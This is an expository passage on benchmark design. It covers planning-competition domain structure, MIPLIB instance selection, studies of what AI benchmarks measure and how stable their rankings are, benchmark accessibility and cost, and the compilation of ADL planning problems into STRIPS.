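The relaxed problem does have a plan, though. Segments 2 and 3 are free at the start and stay free even after a plane enters them. When A moves to segment 2, segment 1 also becomes free, and when B moves to segment 3, so does segment 4. Both planes can then pass through each other to the far end. Each needs three moves, so h+ is 6, and a planner that relies on it would not detect the dead end. If the taxiway had only two segments, neither plane could make the first move even in the relaxed problem, so the planner would detect the dead end.

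Hoffmann sorted the domains into classes by their dead ends and by whether their exit distances have fixed limits. Hoffmann and colleagues count six classes in the 2004 suite, compared with three in 1998, five in 2000 and four in 2002. The 2004 suite has more classes than the 2000 suite only because they count Pipesworld separately. Under the strict definitions, it belongs to the same class as PSR. They made the exception because a planner can undo a complete pumping operation, which takes two actions, but cannot undo either action alone.

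A domain's class can also be a poor guide to its instances. Dining Philosophers is in an apparently easy class because its exit distances have a fixed limit, but that limit is 31, which is too far to search in practice. Airport is in the hardest class, but in all the instances that Hoffmann and colleagues plotted for satisficing planners, the best plan was the same length as a relaxed plan from the starting position. Apparently no plane had to make a detour to let another pass. The longest plan had 694 steps, and the main difficulty was the size of the problem.

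A more basic objection to using h+ as a measure of structure is that it describes problems in the terms used by one family of planners. That family was important. According to Hoffmann, 12 of the 13 satisficing planners in 2004 used relaxed plans in some form. But several also used other techniques, which could matter more. In the large version of PSR, the relaxed plan at the start had no steps, as if the goal had already been reached. Most planners failed early, but Fast Downward, which also used a different kind of estimate, got much further. In Pipesworld without tank limits, relaxed plans were again poor guides, yet the best planners solved every instance shown in under ten seconds.

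The domains may divide quite differently for planners that don't use relaxed plans. In Dining Philosophers, planners that minimised the number of time steps did well because all the philosophers could act at once, and adding more did not increase the number of steps. Planners that minimised the total number of actions soon failed. Hoffmann and colleagues say they used h+ for lack of a better formal tool. h+ can show that a suite is varied for planners that use relaxed plans, but not for planners in general.

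### How many actions add or need each fact

A simpler measure, which does not depend on any particular planner, counts the actions that can make each fact true and the actions that require it. In the van problem, two actions can make "the parcel is in the van" true (loading at the depot or at the shop), and two require it (unloading at either place). The planner has many choices when many actions can make a fact true, and a fact that many actions require is central to the problem.

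The counts show clearly what kind of problem UMTS, the mobile-call domain, poses. In its basic version, each fact has exactly one action that adds it, so the planner only has to choose when to achieve something, not how, which is typical of scheduling. This explains why satisficing planners needed almost no time in this domain. Pipesworld is unusual because the number of actions that add a fact is almost the same as the number that need it. Four of the 2002 domains, by contrast, produced very similar graphs.

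However, the counts depend heavily on how the problem is written. In the small STRIPS version of PSR, more than two-thirds of all actions can add the same fact. In the large version, written in a richer language, the maximum is less than half a percent, even though both versions describe the same kind of power network. Hoffmann and colleagues concede that the data are too abstract to explain much about planners' performance, so the counts are weak evidence that the domains require different methods.

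### Does the choice of problems decide which planner wins?

A more direct test of whether structure matters is to change the problems and see whether the ranking of planners changes. Howe and Dahlman did this with 13 versions of seven planners and 2,057 problems, giving each planner up to 30 minutes per problem.

Howe and Dahlman first asked developers which domains they had used while building their planners. Eight of the nine planners in this comparison did significantly better on those domains than on the rest. One planner, for instance, solved 85% of its development problems and 26% of the others, excluding problems on which it ran out of time. Howe and Dahlman concluded that developers had tailored their planners to these problems, intentionally or not. This is plausible, but the test did not rule out that developers had started with easier problems. The lists of development domains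 were probably incomplete too.

Their next experiment avoids this difficulty. They drew a random sample of domains, ranked the 13 planners by the number of problems solved, and repeated this ten times. With 30 domains in each sample, about half of those available, one planner ranked above the other every time in 44 of the 78 pairs (56%). With five domains, this happened in only 21 pairs (27%).

The ranking was somewhat consistent even with five domains. In 49 of the 78 pairs, the same planner came out ahead in at least eight of the ten samples. But for many pairs, an author who tested a new planner on a handful of domains could have obtained the opposite result with a different handful. The experiment doesn't show which structural differences were responsible for these reversals.

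Even the order in which a problem's parts are written can affect whether a planner solves it. Howe and Dahlman randomly reordered the actions and preconditions in problems from the 2000 competition, making ten versions of each. The reordering doesn't change a problem's meaning, but every planner solved only some versions of certain problems. This happened with about 40% of the problems for the most sensitive planners and 3–4% for the least sensitive. Some apparent differences between problems are therefore only differences in how they are written.

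### MIPLIB 2017: selecting a varied suite by calculation

The organisers of the 2004 planning competition chose domains largely by intuition and measured them afterwards. MIPLIB 2017, a collection of mixed-integer programming problems, made variety part of the selection process. A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. An airline might use one to assign crews to flights, because it cannot assign a fraction of a pilot.

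In *MIPLIB 2017*, Gleixner, Hendel and colleagues (2021) reduced a pool of 5,721 instances to a collection of 1,065. They began by describing each instance with numerical features, such as its size, the share of variables that must be whole numbers, and the types of constraint it contains. Using these features as coordinates places similar instances close together, so a clustering program can divide the pool into groups of similar instances.

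Taking the same number from every group would not be enough, because one instance belongs to several groupings at once. It has a place in a cluster, but it also has a source, and a single contributor may have supplied dozens of near-copies. The team therefore treated the selection as a mixed-integer program of its own. In outline, each instance *i* has a variable *xᵢ*, which is 1 if the instance is kept and 0 if it is not. For each group *g*, a constraint of the form

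*L_g* ≤ sum of *xᵢ* over the instances in *g* ≤ *U_g*

sets the smallest and largest number of instances that the suite may take from it. A solver then looks for the best selection that satisfies all these limits together.

In a further selection, the team chose 240 instances for comparing solvers. This time they also used data on how existing solvers had performed, so that the set would not be dominated by instances that were trivial for most solvers or too hard for all of them. Two instances can have similar features and still favour different solvers, so using performance data brings the selection closer to the kind of structure that determines which solvers succeed.

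The calculation still depends on judgement. People had to decide which features to measure, how to weight them, how many clusters to form, what limits to set and which solvers' results to count. Different choices would have produced a different suite from the same pool. The advantage over an intuitive selection is that these decisions are explicit, so somebody who disagrees with one can change it and run the selection again.

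### Do differently named AI benchmarks measure different things?

Suites for language models often list abilities such as reasoning, knowledge and comprehension, much as a planning suite lists airports and pipelines. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such labels correspond to real differences. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety, and gave a shared label to benchmarks that claimed to measure similar things. They then dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose results depended too much on answer formatting.

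For the remaining 48, they compared how each pair of benchmarks ranked the models. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other. If the labels are meaningful, the correlation between two reasoning benchmarks should be higher than the correlation between a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark.

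Apart from summarisation, benchmarks labelled as testing different capabilities agreed about as strongly as benchmarks with the same label. Results on individual questions showed a similar pattern. Desai and colleagues estimated one ability score per model for a pair of benchmarks, then tried separate scores for each benchmark, and checked which approach better predicted held-out answers. Separate scores helped no more for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark than for two reasoning benchmarks.

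Safety benchmarks had almost the opposite problem, as those with the same label (refusal, safety detection or bias) often disagreed, sometimes ranking the models in nearly unrelated orders. Benchmarks that test whether models refuse harmful requests did differ clearly, as intended, from those that test whether models wrongly refuse harmless ones. Models that did better on the first kind tended to do worse on the second.

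The scoring method also had a strong effect. Benchmarks on which another language model grades free-text answers tended to agree with one another, whatever their labels. When Desai and colleagues separated these benchmarks from the rest, sharing a scoring method predicted agreement and sharing a label no longer did. As with rewriting planning problems, a designer can make two tests appear different just by changing how models answer them.

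A benchmark's label can be misleading, as with BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ agreed more with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks, so a suite that relied on it to cover bias might be adding another reasoning test.

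These results do not prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and a much more capable model is likely to score higher on almost any test. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this general advantage before comparing the benchmarks. Two tests might rank very unequal models in the same order but rank models of similar strength differently. Weak agreement is also hard to interpret, because "safety" may cover several distinct things.

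Averages can hide variety as well. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) calculated how much of the variation in AI agents' benchmark results a single underlying score could explain. That score explained 67.1% of the variation when each benchmark counted as one result, but only 32.0% when each task did. Some of the difference is probably noise, since a result on one task is less reliable than an average over many, and the task data covered only 16 systems. But the benchmarks also differed in how varied their tasks were. In some, a few well-chosen tasks ranked the systems almost exactly as the whole benchmark did, which suggests that many of the other tasks added little.

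### Variety and a stable ranking

Tasks that differ in structure tend to favour different systems, which makes it harder to say which system is best overall. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) examines this problem using social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. It treats models as candidates in an election and tasks as voters.

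Some suites average the models' scores. Others use only their rankings, for example by counting how often each model beats another. For suites of this latter kind, Zhang and Hardt applied a famous theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. It covers suites with at least three tasks and three models, in which the tasks may rank the models in any way. No method of combining the rankings can then meet all of these conditions:

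- No single task decides the result regardless of the others.
- If every task ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the tasks rank those two, and not on which other models take part.

Counting wins violates the last condition. In an example from Zhang and Hardt, nine tasks rank models A, B and C, and then a fourth model, D, joins them:

| Tasks | Order before | Order after |
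|---|---|---|
| Four | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| Three | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| Two | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Before D is added, A beats B on six tasks and C on four, for ten wins. B also has ten and C has seven, so A and B are tied for first place. Adding D gives B nine more wins and A only six, so B leads by 19 to 16. (The paper gives A 17, an error that doesn't change the order.) B moves ahead because it always beats D, even though the relative ranking of A and B is unchanged on every task.

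To see how often this matters, Zhang and Hardt defined measures of diversity and sensitivity. Diversity is the degree to which tasks disagree about the order of the models. With *n* tasks and *m* models, one adds up each model's ranks across all tasks, then adds up the squared differences between these totals and their average to get *S*. Diversity is

1 − 12*S* / (*n*²(*m*³ − *m*)).

Diversity is 0 if all tasks give the same order, and close to 1 if their orders are unrelated. Before D joins the example, the rank totals are 17, 17 and 20, so *S* is 6 and diversity is about 0.96.

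Sensitivity is the largest shift in the overall ranking that supposedly irrelevant changes can cause. For suites that count wins, Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models and searched for the additional models that would disturb their order most. For suites that average scores, they replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which brings the models' scores on that task closer together without, in principle, changing their order.

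More diverse suites were more sensitive. Across the seven suites that average scores and some artificial ones included for comparison, the correlation between diversity and the share of model pairs that swapped ranks was 0.96. GLUE, a collection of rather similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.16, and 11% of its pairs could swap ranks. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixed common sense, mathematics and science, had a diversity of 0.82, and 54% of its pairs could swap ranks. The correlation was weaker, at 0.61, in the 11 suites that count wins, perhaps because many scores were missing and had to be estimated.

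For suites that average scores, the trade-off is partly built into the measures. Making some of a task's answers random has the same effect on the ranking as giving that task less weight, and the sensitivity measure is based on the weights that change the ranking most. If all tasks rank the models the same way, no choice of weights can change the ranking, but if they disagree, some choice probably will. It is debatable whether reducing a task to 1% of its weight, which the main test could allow, is an irrelevant change. But the rankings were fragile under milder changes too. With at least 10% of each task's answers left intact, the model that moved furthest moved 18% to 71% of the largest possible distance, depending on the suite.

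Variety is still useful, because a suite of identical tasks would have a stable ranking but provide no more information than one of its tasks. When tasks favour different systems, an unstable overall ranking reflects a real difference between the tasks, and the results for each task are more informative than the overall winner. The planning competition had faced this problem in 2000. According to Howe and Dahlman, its judges honoured several planners because "it was impossible to say that any one planner was the best".

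Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, reply that Arrow's theorem is less of an obstacle in practice, because it assumes that voters may rank the candidates in any order. They treated metrics, rather than tasks, as the voters and compared models two at a time by majority vote. The result for each pair doesn't depend on the other models, but the results can form a cycle. On one set of logic questions, with accuracy, speed and output length as the metrics, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4.

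Majority comparisons cannot produce circles if the number of metrics is odd and their rankings follow certain regular patterns. In one such pattern, the models can be arranged in a line, for example from small to large, so that each metric ranks models lower the further they are in either direction from a single point. In tests on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, Gordienko and colleagues found that majority comparisons gave a consistent ranking in about 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings.

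The result depended on how similar the metrics were. Three measures of accuracy always gave a consistent ranking, but one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency did so in only 81% of cases. This fits Zhang and Hardt's argument about tasks, that votes are easier to combine when the voters largely agree. The reply also does not challenge their experiments on tasks, because it concerns metrics within a single dataset.

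If no model beats all the others, Gordienko and colleagues recommend that designers report the smallest group of models in which each one beats every model outside the group, instead of forcing a ranking. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning problems. Forty gave a complete ranking and another 21 had a clear winner. On 18 of the remaining 19, the method narrowed the models to a shortlist, from which users could choose according to what mattered most in their application.

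## Accessibility: who can formulate, run and score a benchmark

A realistic and varied suite is little use for comparing systems if hardly any of them can take part. Accessibility involves four separate things:

- **Language:** other people's systems can read the problems.
- **Software and documentation:** the benchmark's code works, and its instructions explain how to use it.
- **Cost:** other groups can afford the computing time, hardware and labour.
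- **Scoring:** somebody else can repeat a run and check the result.

A problem can be accessible but still hard to solve. In the 2004 planning competition, every planner could read the STRIPS version of Satellite, but the best optimal planner solved only 11 of its 36 instances. In contrast, UMTS, the mobile-call domain, was easy for the best satisficing planners, but only two of the seven optimal planners could read it, because it combined numbers with actions that take time.

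### Which planners could read the problems

Eight of the 19 planners in 2004 could handle at least some of ADL. Of the other 11, six handled only pure STRIPS, and five also handled numbers, durations or both. Durations were the most widely supported addition to STRIPS, but only nine planners supported them. Hoffmann and Edelkamp concluded that planners were developing more slowly than the language, and that organisers should be slow to extend it further.

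Teams didn't always run their planners on every problem the planners could read. SGPlan, one of three planners that handled every language feature in use, attempted 96% of the 1,556 instances and solved 1,090. Optop handled the same features but attempted only 3%, because its developer, Drew McDermott, was interested only in the most complicated versions. Hoffmann and Edelkamp regretted not requiring teams to attempt everything they could. Without that requirement, nobody could tell whether a team had skipped a domain because of bad results, lack of interest or an oversight.

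To let the STRIPS planners take part, the organisers divided each domain into versions, which set the constraints in the problem, and formulations, which set the language used to express them. Airport had four versions. One ignored time, one gave actions durations, and one added planes that would land later and block certain runways. The fourth expressed the same landings through artificial actions, for planners that could not read scheduled events. Each version came in an ADL formulation and a STRIPS formulation with the same meaning. Teams chose the formulation that suited their planner, and the organisers evaluated all the results for a version together.

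In earlier competitions, organisers usually produced the STRIPS problems by dropping constraints, so STRIPS and ADL planners were solving different problems. In 2004, their times on the same Munich traffic could be compared. When rewriting a problem made its plans much longer, the organisers treated the result as a separate version because they thought a direct comparison would be unfair.

Evaluating formulations together assumes that the choice of formulation doesn't matter much. Howe and Dahlman's experiment gives reason to doubt this, because just reordering a problem changed whether planners solved it. Hoffmann and colleagues knew that such details could matter, but accepted this for the sake of accessibility.

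The arrangement could also distort the scores. The largest Promela instances didn't fit into STRIPS, but the competition's summary still counted them against planners that could read only STRIPS. In that summary, the STRIPS planner YAHSP has a success rate of 77% on problems without numbers, durations or other additions. Its rate was 92% on the instances that existed in STRIPS.

Some comparisons remained impossible. In the small STRIPS version of PSR, the power-supply domain, the optimal planner SATPLAN solved all 50 instances, more than most satisficing planners did. The versions with larger networks used language features that no optimal planner supported, so the competition couldn't show whether SATPLAN would have done as well on them.

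### Ready-made files or descriptions in words

The planning competition gives every planner a file to read, whereas CSPLib, a library of constraint programming problems, describes its problems in ordinary language for people. In constraint programming, a user states a problem as variables, their possible values and the constraints between them, and a solver looks for values that meet all the constraints.

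The library's founders had intended to devise a formal language for describing its problems. Gent and Walsh (2019) recall in *CSPLib* that Barbara Smith changed their minds at a discussion before the 1999 launch. She argued that choosing a good representation is a critical part of solving a constraint problem, so any formal description might prevent users from finding the best representation.

The eight queens puzzle illustrates her point. The task is to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. One representation has a variable for each of the 64 squares, recording whether it holds a queen. Another has a variable for each of the eight columns, giving the row of that column's queen. The first allows 2⁶⁴ combinations, or about 18 quintillion. The second allows only 8⁸, or about 17 million, because it puts exactly one queen in each column. If a library supplied only a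 file with the 64-variable version, every solver would have to start from the larger problem.

Gent and Walsh admit that CSPLib fails on ease of use. A researcher can load a file from MIPLIB, or from SATLib (a similar library of logic problems), and start. With CSPLib, the researcher has to understand the problem description, work out a good representation and program it. Results are also harder to compare, because a fast time may be due to a clever representation rather than the solver. A shared file removes this difficulty, but it may favour solvers that suit its representation.

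The planning competition had a similar problem with its track for hand-tailored planners, which people could adapt to each domain. Hoffmann and Edelkamp thought that a fair result would have to reflect how much work the adaptation took, but nobody could suggest an adequate way to measure that. No hand-tailored planners entered in 2004, partly because their developers would have had to study the new, more complicated domains.

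A library also needs people to contribute problems. By 2019, researchers had cited the paper that introduced CSPLib more than 300 times, but nobody had submitted a problem for about a year. Gent and Walsh suspect that almost every benchmark library has this trouble, because contributors get little credit. CSPLib's editors now provide a ready-made citation for each problem and have held conference sessions where people write new entries together.

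### Whether the software works

A planner needs only a file in a standard language, but many newer benchmarks need their own software to present tasks and score answers. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 AI benchmarks on 46 criteria, using the benchmarks' papers, websites and code. On a scale from 0 to 15, where 10 meant that a benchmark partly met a criterion, the average was 10.1 for documentation but only 6.2 for implementation, which includes providing usable code. Seventeen benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for reproducing their published results, and another four had one for only some of the results. The widely used MMLU had the lowest score of the 24.

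These figures describe benchmarks as of 2024, and the scoring gave a contact address as much weight as working evaluation code. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested accessibility more directly in *Benchmark of Benchmarks* by trying to run the code of 31 safety benchmarks for language models, published between November 2022 and November 2024. Two doctoral researchers independently followed each benchmark's instructions, with a limit of four hours, and the study counted the better of their two results.

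Of the benchmarks, 39% ran without changes, 29% ran after the researchers had fixed something, 10% didn't run, and the rest had no public code to try. Installation instructions were flawless for 16%. The most common faults were mismatched versions of other software and references to files that existed only on the authors' own computers. These faults are usually easy to fix, but users may fix them in different ways, so results published under the same benchmark's name may come from different tests.

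Chu and colleagues found no significant improvement in runnability over the two years. Benchmarks published since then may be easier to run, and safety benchmarks may not be typical. They also found that papers whose code ran without changes attracted more citations than papers with no accessible code, but found no detectable link between code quality and citations. The link between working code and citations may not be causal, but it suggests that researchers care more about whether a benchmark works than about how well its code is written.

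AI agents may soon do the setup. *DeployBench* (2026) tested whether agents based on five leading models could get published research code running on a bare machine. Across 51 tasks, the success rate ranged from 7.8% to 51.0%, depending on the model. In more than half of the failures, the agent stopped of its own accord before the code was working. All five models used the same surrounding software, so other agents might do better, and newer models probably will.

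Software also needs upkeep. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes how the maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a test for AI agents, audit its tasks and run continuous checks. Corrections can change the scores, so the paper reports how each task's pass rate changed between versions 2.0 and 2.1. Without these figures, a reader could mistake the effect of a repaired task for an improvement in AI.

### What a run costs

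In 2004, each planner had up to half an hour of processor time and one gigabyte of memory per instance. A planner that used the full half hour on each of the 1,556 instances would have needed 778 hours, or more than a month. Teams did not need powerful computers of their own, because they logged in to a machine in Freiburg.

The organisers allowed each planner only one run per instance, partly to save processor time. Some planners make random choices and may succeed on one attempt but fail on the next, so the results can't show how much a planner's score depended on luck. Single runs were still common twenty years later. BetterBench found that 14 of the 24 benchmarks it assessed neither ran the same model several times nor reported how uncertain their results were.

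With a fixed budget, repeating each run more times means testing on fewer problems. *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025) advises researchers to choose the balance based on their research question. To study whether a method works widely, they need many different problems, even if each gets fewer runs. The paper also suggests starting with the easy problems, so that researchers find programming errors before beginning the computationally demanding runs.

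Cost can also determine what a benchmark contains. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026) introduces Artisan-Bench, which tests whether agents can write scripts that reproduce the results of software engineering papers. To keep the benchmark affordable and portable, its designers left out any paper whose code needs special hardware (such as graphics processors) or a non-public online service. This is sensible, but a high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can reproduce research that depends on either.

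### Whether others can check the score

A program can check a plan fairly easily by applying the actions one by one and testing whether the goal holds at the end. Checking a whole competition is harder. In the 2004 competition, teams ran their own planners and could modify them while the results were coming in. The organisers trusted them not to build in answers for particular domains. At the end, each team submitted its program, and the organisers tested a sample of the reported results.

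Hoffmann and Edelkamp thought it completely infeasible to run everything themselves, because the planners were prototypes that could fail over tiny differences in language or programming environment. Counting every such failure against a planner would have given too much weight to small programming errors. They published all the plans and running times so others could examine them. But the prizes depended on how well the organisers judged that each planner scaled to larger instances, and the organisers said many of these decisions were very close.

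Testing AI agents involves much more to record. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two reports whose scores for the same model on the same programming benchmark differed by about ten points. The model had been run with different surrounding software in each, and after an afternoon's reading the researchers still couldn't tell which figure to cite. They then checked 12 benchmark papers for details such as test version, model settings and cost, and scored each paper from 0 to 1. The four papers on older question-and-answer or coding tests averaged 0.66, while the eight on agents averaged 0.38. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models or identified the exact software environment. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, so the averages are rough.

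The simplest way to make scoring repeatable is to publish the questions and answers, but developers may then train their models on them, deliberately or not. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined whether public benchmarks saturate sooner as a result, using a sample of 60 language-model benchmarks. It counted a benchmark as saturated when the best models' scores were close to the highest level seen and too similar to tell apart reliably. Nearly half showed saturation, but public test data did not appear to make a difference. However, only four of the benchmarks were private, which is too few to rule out a difference.

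### The dispute over STRIPS

More systems can run a benchmark written in a simple language, but such a benchmark may also encourage researchers to work only on what that language can express. Hoffmann and colleagues report the complaint that STRIPS distracts the field from problems with time and numbers, which may be different in nature. The reply is that "a new idea is easier to try in a simple language," as Hoffmann and Edelkamp put it, and that many of planning's core algorithms came from work on STRIPS. Examples are relaxed plans and planning graphs, which record the facts a planner might be able to reach after each step.

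The reply is right about how ideas begin, but if most researchers work in STRIPS, most inventions will come from STRIPS, whether or not it is the best place to look for them. The history of the competition also suggests that developers respond to what the organisers include. Settlers, a domain about building houses, railways and sawmills in an unsettled area, expresses most of its rules through numbers. In 2002, the best planner solved only the six smallest Settlers instances. The organisers used the same instances again in 2004 as a challenge, and SGPlan solved every one that had a solution, each in under 15 seconds. Only three planners solved any of them, so the domain was not very accessible, but without it this progress would have been much harder to see.

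Hoffmann and Edelkamp wanted future competitions to keep both STRIPS and the richer languages. This seems best, provided that good results in STRIPS don't become a reason to neglect the richer languages. The 2004 organisers gave satisficing planners separate prizes for problems with and without time and numbers, so a planner that could handle only STRIPS could win a prize without obscuring what other planners had achieved.

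## Rewriting a problem in a simpler language instead of dropping its constraints

The organisers of the 2000 competition dropped constraints from the lift domain to fit it into STRIPS, a simpler language, and as a result the planner could keep passengers from getting in or out. In the fuller version, the planner decides only where the lift stops, and the effects of a stop depend on who is waiting and who is on board. STRIPS can't express such conditional effects. Hoffmann and colleagues note that passengers in the STRIPS version still got in only at their own floor and out only at their destination.

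Suppose two passengers must not share the lift. A real controller has to plan its stops around this rule, but a planner that controls each passenger can leave one of them waiting.

For the 2004 competition, the organisers turned to compilation, which means automatically rewriting a problem in a simpler language while keeping its meaning. Hoffmann and Edelkamp hoped this would give the STRIPS problems a much more interesting structure. But compilation has its own drawbacks, which depend on the features of the richer language it has to remove.

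### Removing logical formulas

The organisers' method for removing formulas goes back to work by Gazen and Knoblock in 1997. A safety rule from the Airport domain shows how it works. A plane may move into a segment of taxiway only if no other plane is blocking that segment. In ADL, this is a single condition: there is no plane that is different from the moving plane and blocks the segment. With three planes, A, B and C, the conversion takes four steps:

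1. **Expand the quantifiers.** The list of planes is known, so the converter can replace "there is no plane that" with a statement about A, B and C by name. It must not be the case that A is a different plane and blocks the segment, or that B is and does, or that C is and does.
2. **Push the negations inward.** The part about A becomes "A is the moving plane, or A does not block the segment". The parts about B and C change in the same way, and all three must hold.
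3. **Replace negated facts with new ones.** STRIPS can't test whether a fact is false. The converter therefore adds a new fact, "A is not blocking the segment", and changes every relevant action so that this fact is true exactly when the old one is false.
4. **Split the alternatives into separate actions.** STRIPS has no "or", so the converter lists every way of choosing one alternative for each plane and makes a copy of the action for each.

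Three planes with two alternatives each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 copies, and *n* planes give 2ⁿ. The largest Airport instances have 15 moving planes, which would give 32,768 copies. Most of these would be useless. For example, one of the eight copies for three planes requires A, B and C all to be the moving plane.

The converter can avoid this growth by first filling in the action's parameters, which are the blanks in an action description, such as which plane moves and which segments it moves between. If the converter fills in A as the moving plane, then "A is the moving plane" is true, which settles the condition for A. "B is the moving plane" and "C is the moving plane" are false, so B and C must not be blocking the segment. That leaves one list of two facts, which needs only one action. Repeating this for B and C gives three actions instead of eight, or 15 instead of 32,768 if there are 15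 planes.

This works because no action can change which plane is which, and planning researchers call such facts static. The layout of the airport is static too, so once the segments, directions and type of plane are fixed, the converter can work out in advance which segments will become unsafe behind the plane. The move action's conditional effects all depend on static facts, so the converter can eliminate them as well.

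Trüg, Hoffmann and Nebel describe the resulting STRIPS version in *Applying Automatic Planning Systems to Airport Ground-Traffic Control*. It has a separate action for each possible move between two segments by each type of plane, and the only remaining parameter is the plane's name. The actions now include the airport's layout, so every traffic situation needs its own domain file. With 1,408 action descriptions and 15 planes, a planner that fills in the names gets 21,120 actions. A quick check for actions that can never become possible reduces these to 13,100.

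The table gives the largest number of action descriptions in any instance before and after removing formulas and conditional effects. The figures for power supply restoration (PSR) include rules as well as actions.

| Domain | In ADL | In STRIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Airport | 5 | 1,408 |
| Dining Philosophers | 11 | 840 |
| Optical Telegraph | 11 | 3,345 |
| PSR, medium-sized version | 7 | 3,560 |

Some of the larger deadlock problems produced STRIPS files too big to store on disk. Hoffmann and colleagues still considered larger files acceptable for the sake of accessibility, because most planners fill in all the parameters before they start searching anyway. They also concluded that researchers should pay more attention to planners that can work without filling in all the parameters first.

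### Removing conditional effects

Fixing the parameters doesn't help when a conditional effect depends on something that changes during the plan. The standard example is a briefcase that, when carried to another place, takes only the objects inside with it. The converter can't determine in advance which objects will be in the briefcase at each point in the plan.

One solution is enumeration, in which the converter writes a separate move action for every possible set of contents (nothing, only the pen, only the book, both, and so on). Each action requires exactly those objects to be inside and moves all of them. Ten objects therefore need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies of the move action. Exactly one copy fits any situation, so plans stay the same length and the planner has the same real choices as before. But each further object doubles the number of copies, and 20 objects would need more than a million.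 Hoffmann and colleagues put the practical limit at between 10 and 20 conditional effects in one action, and note that real operations often have more.

The other solution, from the computer scientist Bernhard Nebel, keeps a single move action but makes the planner handle the objects one at a time. After each move, ordinary actions are impossible until the planner has checked every object. Each object has two new actions. "Take along" is possible only if the object is in the briefcase, and "leave" only if it isn't. Both mark the object as checked. Once all ten objects are checked, a final action makes ordinary actions possible again.

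Nebel's method adds only 21 actions (two for each object and one to finish), but every move needs 11 extra steps (ten checks and the final action). A five-move plan grows from five steps to 60.

The extra steps involve no real decisions, but a general-purpose planner may not detect this. It can check the ten objects in any of 3,628,800 orders, all with the same result. The converter could impose one order, but this would require still more artificial facts.

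Relaxed plans also become less useful. In a relaxed plan, new moves don't cancel earlier checks, so each of the ten objects needs to be checked only once, however many moves the real plan needs. Relaxed plans can therefore badly underestimate the remaining work.

### Why one cost or the other is unavoidable

No method can avoid both drawbacks in every case, as Nebel (2011) proved in *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms*, which dates from 2000.

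The proof uses a precise measure of how much longer plans become. Suppose the original plan has *L* steps. A conversion preserves plan length "exactly" if the new plan has at most *L* + *k* steps, and "linearly" if it has at most *c* × *L* + *k* steps, where *c* and *k* are the same for every problem. It preserves plan length "polynomially" if the limit is a polynomial in *L* and the size of the problem. The briefcase method preserves plan length polynomially but not linearly, because each move takes *n* + 2 steps when there are *n* objects, so no single value of *c* is large enough for every problem.

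Nebel showed that a conversion can remove conditional effects while keeping the description to a polynomial size if plan length may grow polynomially, but not if it may grow only linearly.

The proof's main idea is to count plans. Suppose there are 20 switches, 20 lamps that are all off, and one action that makes every lamp match its switch. The switches have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible settings, and with conditional effects, this one action reaches the goal from any of them.

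Without conditional effects, an action makes the same changes whatever the switches' positions. Each plan therefore always leaves the lamps in the same state, so no two settings can share a plan, and more than a million settings need more than a million plans. But 100 actions allow only 1,010,100 plans of one to three steps, so some settings need longer plans or more actions. Adding switches makes the shortage worse, because each one doubles the number of settings, while the number of short plans grows much more slowly if the number of actions is polynomial. The full proof also rules out getting around this by encoding the switches and lamps differently.

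Nebel set no limit on how long the conversion may take, so a faster computer would not help. But the conversion must translate the actions without using the initial situation or the goal. Otherwise, it could solve the problem itself and give the planner a trivial one.

Converting logical formulas involves a similar trade-off. Nebel showed that the conversion can avoid the growth caused by splitting alternatives if the planner evaluates each formula piece by piece, but this again makes plans longer.

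Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in STRIPS and in all the richer languages that Nebel compared. Converting a problem to a simpler language can therefore make its description or its plans far larger without changing its complexity class.

The 2004 organisers used enumeration wherever they could, because they expected the artificial steps of Nebel's method to mislead planners. They needed his method for only one version of one domain, PSR.

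*An Effective Polynomial Technique for Compiling Conditional Effects Away* (Gerevini, Percassi and Scala, 2024) presents a compilation method that takes into account how an action's conditional effects depend on one another. As a result, it adds fewer artificial facts and produces shorter plans than earlier methods. The paper's experiments also show that compilation can be more efficient than using an optimal planner that supports conditional effects directly.

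The alternative is to improve the planners. Optimal planners often rely on estimates that never exceed the true distance to the goal, but few methods for calculating these estimates can handle conditional effects. *Abstraction Heuristics for Classical Planning Tasks with Conditional Effects* (Pozo and Seipp, 2025) extends three more methods to handle them. On problems with conditional effects, the extended methods were competitive with the best existing ones and often better.

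There is some evidence that conversion can hide useful information even in the lift domain. In January 2014, a developer wrote on the issue tracker of the planner Fast Downward that some lift problems had a lower estimated distance to the goal after conversion. An estimate that never exceeds the true distance is less informative when it is lower. However, the developer warned that a fault in the planner's support for conditional effects might explain the difference.

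### Derived predicates and timed events

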